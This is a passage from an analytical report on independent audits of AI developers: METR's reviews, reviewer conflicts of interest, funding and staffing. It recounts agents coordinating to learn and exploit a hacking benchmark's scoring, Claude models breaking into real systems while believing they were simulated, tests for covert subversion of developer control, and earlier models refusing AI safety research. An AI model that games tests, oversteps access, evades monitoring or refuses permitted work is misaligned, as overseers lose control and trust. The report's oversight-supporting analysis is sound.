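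They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read what the agents had written about their reasons, but could not rerun the model in the same situation with one thing changed to see whether it behaved differently. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from the company. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

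Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which is as much as some estimates of the cost of an entire limited audit at the lowest assurance level (AAL-1). The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages and made some bad mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it.

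The overall counts are more trustworthy than the accounts of what particular agents were thinking, because the investigators could check the counts against samples of the raw data but often had to accept the AI's summary of a long transcript.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. They left out how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the full extent of the break-in and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR called after the attack for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how they arose from training and deployment. The August investigation examined the agents' stated motives but could not trace them to training.

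OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private version of the report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues said that any other removal important to their conclusions was noted in the text. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

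OpenAI published its own account of the attack, based partly on the investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see that account before it was published, and checking it was outside their remit, so their work shouldn't be taken as confirming everything in it.

### How government testing differs

Government institutes usually begin by testing the model rather than reviewing the developer's argument. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests therefore produce new evidence about the model, but leave less time to examine how the developer interprets its own results.

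Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 shows how the two approaches can complement each other. The institute had tested earlier Claude models and found that they often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did so much less. METR, which had only read about the behaviour, objected that this improvement meant little without an explanation. Anthropic then explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, but the explanation is not public.

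### Reviews since October 2026

In May, METR criticised Anthropic for ignoring the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before fully automating it. On 5 November, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

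The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Their help presumably made the investigation much better informed but less independent.

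METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Scripps News reported some disagreement within METR's team. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that its expectations biased the result.

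METR used staff opinion more cautiously than Anthropic had. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This is compatible with a mere doubling of overall progress. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

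1 / ((1 − s) + s / 12)

which equals 2 when s is about 0.55. METR found the staff's answers consistent with a doubling but difficult to interpret, and its main figure came from the benchmark scores.

Outsiders can check little of METR's review of Anthropic. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to thezvi. METR could still describe its access in general terms, say that material was missing, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. The reason is plausible,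 but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR had to trust that Anthropic's data were complete.

METR has also agreed to investigate four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic (2026) says the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. That is much longer than the six days at OpenAI. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the incident period, which should help METR find out whether the incidents were part of a pattern, and it allows employees to share confidential information. The Indian Express notes that the November report is separate from this investigation.

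The investigation was useful even before METR reported anything. Anthropic had first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR in August, its staff discovered transcripts that the first search had missed, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were biased towards that belief and behaved recklessly.

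### What METR re-derived

METR lists no rerun or rebuild of a developer's own test among the evidence for any of these reviews.

| Review | Reading review | Rerun or rebuild | Own-method test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Yes, with a checklist and one employee interview | None listed | Earlier measurements of task length | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Yes, with over two dozen questions | None listed | Task length and cheating | Agreed, with doubts about the alignment assessment |
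| Automated research and development, May 2026 | Yes, with over two dozen questions | None listed | Earlier evaluations, which helped decide the verdict | Conclusion accepted, evidence inadequate |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Yes, on private information from four companies | None listed | Yes, on internal and public models | Small rogue deployments plausible |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Not of OpenAI's own report | Impossible for the main model | New analysis of OpenAI's records | About 700 agents joined the attack |
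| Anthropic's pace of research, November 2026 | Yes, with about 15 interviews | None listed | New analysis of Anthropic's data | Progress about twice as fast |

In the last two reviews, METR reached its own findings but relied on records the developer supplied. If those records were wrong or incomplete, its findings could be wrong too, however careful its analysis. METR guarded against this best in the Hugging Face investigation, by tracing a random sample of messages.

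Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to reproduce some of the developer's tests at every assurance level above the lowest. METR had access well beyond the lowest level in several of these reviews, yet nobody outside Anthropic seems to have rerun even the experiment that Anthropic admitted was flawed. At $4,000 per rerun, the figure assumed in the previous section, 100 reruns would have cost as much as the credits the investigators used at OpenAI in six days.

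## How reviewers are kept independent of the companies they check

METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has admitted that its wish to stay on good terms with them affected what it published. Money is therefore only one way a developer can influence a reviewer. The developer may also choose who does the review, decide what they can see, edit or block their report, and offer them their next job.

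### Choosing and paying the reviewer

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. Suppose an evaluation has a serious flaw, and each of five qualified reviewers, working separately, has a 60 per cent chance of reporting it. If one of the five is chosen at random, the flaw stays hidden 40 per cent of the time. If the developer can hear all five opinions in private and publish the one it prefers, the flaw stays hidden unless all five report it, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. The developer can therefore get a clean report about 92 per cent of the time without anyone lying.

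Payment adds to the pressure, because a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to please the client. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, where bond sellers before the 2008 crash could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. There is decent evidence that who pays affects ratings. In the early 1970s the agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. When Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

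The best test of a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for a new system, in which each plant was assigned an auditor at random. The auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements. Independent engineers then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

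Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better people. The plants responded to the more accurate reports by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

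The Gujarat experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was checked, so it doesn't prove that pooled payment works by itself. Its results don't establish what a pooled fund would achieve if developers still chose their reviewers and nobody repeated any of the work.

Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy for some AI evaluations and the hardest for others. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later with the same instrument. The nearest equivalent in AI is to rerun a sample of a reviewer's tests. If a reviewer had falsified 10 of 40 results, a random sample of 8 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one false result. Rerunning those 8 would cost $32,000 at the $4,000 per rerun assumed earlier. But nobody can cheaply back-check a reviewer who read a risk report and found it convincing, or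 who searched a model for a hidden objective and found nothing.

Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have known the truth and hidden it. But an AI evaluation team that fails to find a hidden objective may have tried as hard as it could, and better incentives won't give it skills it doesn't have. Random assignment is also harder in AI because the field has a few dozen organisations and only some can test for scheming or biological weapons. Choosing at random among the qualified ones would still stop the developer from picking its own reviewer.

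Finally, Gujarat's regulator could require plants to submit to audits. According to NPR, no law in force at the end of September 2026 required AI developers to undergo outside evaluation, and the EU's AI Act only recommended it for large ones. A developer that didn't like the auditor it had drawn could have declined the audit.

### What financial auditors have tried

Companies still pay their financial auditors directly, so regulators have tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also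 has a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, since managers shouldn't pick the people who check their accounts. An AI developer could copy this at little expense by having independent directors, rather than its head of research, appoint its reviewers.

Under EU rules, an audit firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its income from one listed client for three years running must tell the client's audit committee and discuss how to protect its independence. A small AI reviewer could exceed 15 per cent with a single contract. If it earned $5 million a year, one audit at the second of the four assurance levels (AAL-2), priced at about $1 million, would provide 20 per cent of its income.

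Rotation means replacing the auditor after a fixed period, so that the auditor and the company don't become too comfortable with each other and the auditor knows that a successor will check the same accounts. In the United States, an audit firm must replace its lead partner every five years but can keep the client. Italy has long made listed companies replace the whole firm after nine years. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there spent about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year, and that audit quality was lower in the first three years than later on. Rotation may still deter misconduct in ways that such measures miss. AI systems change much faster than company accounts, so a new AI reviewer would probably have more to learn than a new auditor.

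The evidence is mixed on Brundage and colleagues' proposal that lead auditors sign their findings. Carcello and Li (2013) found that the quality of financial audits in the UK improved after lead partners had to sign reports in their own names, though fees also rose. The United States later made firms name the partner in a public filing but didn't require a signature, and Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement. Signatures are easy to add and worth having, but they can't do much by themselves.

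Inspecting the auditors' own work seems more promising. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They review the working papers from some of each firm's audits. In about 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. This figure overstates the usual failure rate because the inspectors choose many audits for their apparent risk, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong. Still, investors could not have learned from the audit reports that the evidence was insufficient.

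Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors who were open to PCAOB inspection with auditors in countries that refused to let the inspectors in. The study found that those open to inspection were more likely to report doubts about a client's survival and serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could punish bad auditors by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. These organisations would gain from greater demand for audits, but they would also have to show an inspector their transcripts, their settings and their records of what they asked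 for and didn't get. Developers would therefore have to let one more outsider read confidential material.

### Paying reviewers from a pool

Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy, so no company can stop paying an inspector it dislikes. Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar for AI reviewers. The largest developers would each pay a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the reviewers. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, for example, each developer would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels.

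A contribution of $50 million would buy about fifty AAL-2 audits, probably more than the field could staff. The cost to developers would be small compared with the spending it is based on. The benefit is that a reviewer would risk less by reporting bad news. If developers pay reviewers directly, an offended developer can take away all the business it gives that reviewer. If five developers contribute equally to a fund, an offended one can take away only a fifth of the fund's money, and if the law makes contributions compulsory, it can take away nothing.

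Whether the fund keeps reviewers independent depends on who runs it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should start the fund and that an independent non-profit should administer it, with advice from industry and civil society. If developers dominated the board, they would still be choosing their own reviewers. The fund would also have to define who counts as a qualified reviewer, and strict criteria could exclude small groups with unusual skills.

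In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture's Faculty directly for its embedded evaluators, because the work was important and urgent. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a developer should do no other major business with it. NPR noted that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. A pooled fund wouldn't remove it, because one part of Accenture would still be promoting Anthropic's tools to customers while another part looked for faults in them.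 A reviewer with no other business with the developer would avoid the problem, and so might a consultancy that gave up the sales work.

### Access as leverage

Unpaid reviewers can still depend on the developer's goodwill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to choosing their words carefully because they want developers "to let us back in". METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. A developer doesn't need to threaten a reviewer, because the reviewer knows the developer can give its next model to someone else.

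Developers also control the timetable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms, and that only a legal requirement would change this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cautions that when companies commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, they tend to do the minimum, and reviewers find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Both may be right, because a legal requirement would be more useful for securing access and time, which developers have reasons to limit, than for making anyone act on the findings.

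AEF-1 is the reviewers' own attempt to improve the conditions they work under, and several evaluation organisations have adopted its "minimum operating conditions". Besides the guideline of 20 business days, it includes questions about the conditions of the evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest, and reviewers publish their answers. In practice, this makes bad conditions visible but doesn't prevent them. SecureBio, for instance, disclosed that it had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and that it had reduced the scope of its work. Readers can therefore discount the result, which is an improvement over a system card stating only that outsiders tested the model. But SecureBio still went ahead with a fifth of the recommended time. If every organisation that had adopted AEF-1 refused such terms, developers would have to offer better ones or do without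 those reviewers, but one organisation can't achieve much by refusing alone.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging the leading developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as its own safety staff. This would make it harder to punish one critical group, because the others could still notice the same problems. It would also let readers compare findings, which is useful since reviewers often differ. But it would take more of the developer's staff time and increase the number of people who could leak its secrets.

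### Inspectors on the premises

Nuclear power regulation is an example of strong access rights for reviewers who work inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The owner must give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. The owner's staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The commission employs the inspectors and generally moves them to another site after seven years at most. The industry pays most of the commission's costs through fees, but an owner can't choose its inspectors or switch to another regulator.

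Even resident inspectors miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while inspectors were posted at the plant. Being on site helps only if inspectors look in the right place and follow up on what they see. They may also come to share the staff's view of what is normal, which is the main reason for rotating them.

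An AI developer would find this arrangement harder to accept than a power company does, because rival developers could use much of what an inspector sees. But the nuclear rules show that "access equal to an employee's" can be defined precisely and enforced. They specify who gets in and how quickly, and they forbid anyone from preparing the staff for a visit.

### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

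In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised the evaluators access similar to an employee's.

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In a post included in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was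 losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different account, telling CNBC that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. After the three published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied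 ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside reviewers.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has published neither its evidence nor the specific acts it objected to, and an employee who had leaked secrets would have reason to deny it. But the dismissals could weaken outside reviews whichever account is right. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. His claim comes from one side of a dispute, though such fear would hardly be surprising. Outside reviewers rely on staff to mention experiments that went wrong and logs that nobody thought to hand over, and staff will mention less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

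A written rule about what employees may tell a reviewer would protect both sides. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reviewers to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees would need the same protection, because a developer can fire employees who talk to METR, even though it can't fire METR's staff.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sets out the terms, quoting OpenAI and the reviewers. The agreement with METR centres on one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

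| Reviewer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with OpenAI able to withhold some material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | That run only, with a broader review of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
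| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The agreements are useful, particularly because METR can set its own priorities within the run and test the model at different points in training. But they don't give reviewers as much access as employees have. According to thezvi, the reviewers can't use OpenAI's Slack, where its staff hold much of their discussion, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the review teams and decide which of its staff they speak to. OpenAI has reasonable grounds for security checks on people who will see its models, but a veto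 without a stated reason would let it exclude its harshest critics.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving reviewers the access it had promised and now treated the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said reviewers had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating. Neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

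If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't do most of what it planned. It set out to examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests couldn't provoke such behaviour, that models hadn't attempted it during internal use, and that someone could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from part of one training run might support the first claim for that model, but they would provide very little evidence about how OpenAI's staff use its models at work. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be awkward for OpenAI but better for readers than a confident verdict based on inadequate evidence.

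### Who may edit the report

Developers have good reason to see a review before publication, since they can correct factual errors and remove details that would help a weapon-maker or a competitor. But they can also use this access to remove unfavorable findings. In METR's report on four developers, a company could even withdraw from the exercise without the public finding out. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct facts but not influence conclusions. They would also send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and publish a redacted version. A developer would gain less from redacting merely embarrassing findings if a regulator had the full report.

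Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more careful than most. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. OpenAI gives up little secrecy by granting them, because Apollo can report that evidence is missing without revealing it.

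A more unusual term bars Apollo from publishing anything based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects readers from gossip and puts OpenAI on record as having confirmed a claim, which is useful if the claim later turns out to be false. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't get the logs, the public learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Infobae adds that the parties must keep a record of formal conversations, and that Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with authorised employees. After October's dismissals, an engineer might well decide not to tell Apollo about the monitoring system.

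### The reviewer's next job

Review organisations and developers recruit from the same small group of people. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work there may still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so they would profit if the company they review does well. A developer may also want to buy the reviewer's organisation. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

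The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a person may not move between a reviewer and a company it checks. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a member of an audit team generally has to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. Otherwise, the audit firm can't continue as the client's auditor. Senior US bank examiners who have spent at least two months of their final year in charge of examining one bank must also wait a year before working for it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for AI auditors moving in either direction, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties.

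Such rules are hard to follow in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies they check. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It has disclosed that it shares a research centre with AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills an evaluation needs against possible bias.

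How many reviewers a ban on former employees removes depends heavily on how broad it is. Suppose the world has 300 qualified reviewers, 80 of whom left one of four developers in the past two years, 20 from each. A two-year ban on all review work by former employees would remove all 80, more than a quarter of the total. A ban on reviewing only one's former employer would leave 280 available to review any one developer. The narrower ban protects against most of the obvious conflicts, provided that former employees also sell their shares or avoid reviews that could affect the share price.

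A temporary ban on moving from reviewer to developer would deter some people from becoming reviewers, since developers are large employers in this field. Reviewers could be paid while they wait, but a full working year at $150 an hour would cost about $300,000, as much as the cheapest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It would make sense to limit the ban to the people who lead a review and write its conclusions, and to ask everyone else to disclose job talks and withdraw from the review when those talks begin.

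Rotation involves a similar choice, because a new team is more independent but needs longer to prepare. Suppose a review lasts eight weeks, and a team that knows the developer's systems needs one week to prepare while a new team needs three. The familiar team has seven weeks for testing and the new one has five, so rotation cuts testing time by nearly 30 per cent. In the four days SecureBio had, a new team might not finish preparing. Koivula and Tlaie want organisations that work with a single developer to rotate after a set period. Another option, which would lose less testing time, is to replace the lead reviewer every few years, keep some of the team, and have a second organisation rerun a sample of the team's tests every year. The team would keep its knowledge of the systems, and people with no stake in the earlier verdict would check its work.

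## Keeping reviewing posts funded, filled and qualified

A developer can rotate its reviewers, or have a second organisation rerun part of their work, only if there are enough reviewers, and there are very few. Donors have recently given METR, the best-known reviewing organisation, money faster than it can hire people, while other useful projects run on grants that would barely pay for one or two METR researchers for a year.

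### Why checking tends to lapse

Suppose a review costs $1 million, and one review in twenty catches a flaw that would otherwise do $100 million of damage. On average, each review prevents $5 million of damage, well above its cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the average review saves it only $500,000, so a developer that thought only about its own money wouldn't buy one.

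The other nineteen reviews find nothing of the kind. A finance director who has paid for five of them, all with clean reports, will be tempted to cut the sixth, because nobody can point to a disaster that a clean report prevented. Clean reports are still useful, since they give people grounds to rely on the developer's claims.

Investors fund testing when a customer benefits directly. Vals AI, a start-up that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. A business choosing a model has much more reason to pay to find out which one does its work best than to find out whether a model would sabotage its developer.

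Researchers also have reasons to avoid checking. Someone who reruns the hypothetical developer's hacking test and gets 12 of 40 again has very little to publish, whereas inventing a new test yields a paper. Researchers also have little incentive to make their own work easy to check. Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021) found in *The Reproducibility of Economics Research* that economics papers with reproducible results earned no more citations than other papers.

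Developers compete with independent reviewers for the same people and pay extremely well. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR can't avoid this competition because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore needs people who follow the latest research closely, many of whom could work at a developer instead. She added that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree.

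### More money than people

Fundraising no longer seems to be METR's main problem. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. By comparison, Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists contributions of $13.6 million for all of 2024 and an operating budget of $8.2 million. The new commitments also far exceed what METR had asked for. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

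The staff has grown much more slowly. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in between, when METR had around 35 employees, Barnes told Business Insider it was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent rather than money.

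Low pay doesn't explain the shortage. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement offered $286,000 to $503,000, and its *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies. But a non-profit can't offer shares that might multiply in value. If the average employee costs METR $500,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, 50 people cost $25 million a year, and $71 million would fund them for almost three years.

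Hiring by one reviewing organization doesn't always increase the total number of outside reviewers. Two of METR's recent recruits, Joe Benton and Josh Engels, did add to it, because they came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Ryan Greenblatt was at Redwood Research, on contract to METR, when he helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR now lists him among its technical staff. If he has moved permanently, METR has gained a reviewer from Redwood and the total hasn't changed.

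Reviewing from inside developers also takes a lot of people. Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Six is about a quarter of the 25 technical staff METR names on its website. The same arrangement at four developers would take 24 researchers.

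METR's list of publications shows how few releases it can cover. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least six leading models: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The list includes pre-release evaluation summaries for two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. METR also did other work in those months, including reviews of risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents.

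A rough calculation suggests how many people full coverage would need. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and separate teams of six test every model for hacking, biology and loss of control. If each test takes the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard suggests, the total is

5 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 team-days a year

At 220 working days a year, this work would take between five and six teams, or about 33 people, and cost roughly $16 million a year, a small sum for the industry. But releases don't arrive evenly. If three developers finish a model in the same month, testing them all takes nine teams, or 54 people, and having a second team check each result would double that. If the field is staffed for the average month, reviewers will keep having to choose between a rushed test and none, as SecureBio did with Astra.

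METR concedes in a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that its evaluations lack the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require. Besides researchers, it will need security staff for as long as it has access to unreleased models. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

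Governments can offer steadier jobs but usually pay less. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and paid technical staff up to £145,000 (under $200,000), well below the bottom of METR's advertised range. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. In the United States, Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, less than METR raised that year.

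Governments partly make up for this by paying outsiders. The UK institute helps fund METR, and METR has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing loss of control. These arrangements give governments expertise they couldn't easily hire, but they don't increase the total number of experts.

### Paying for posts rather than projects

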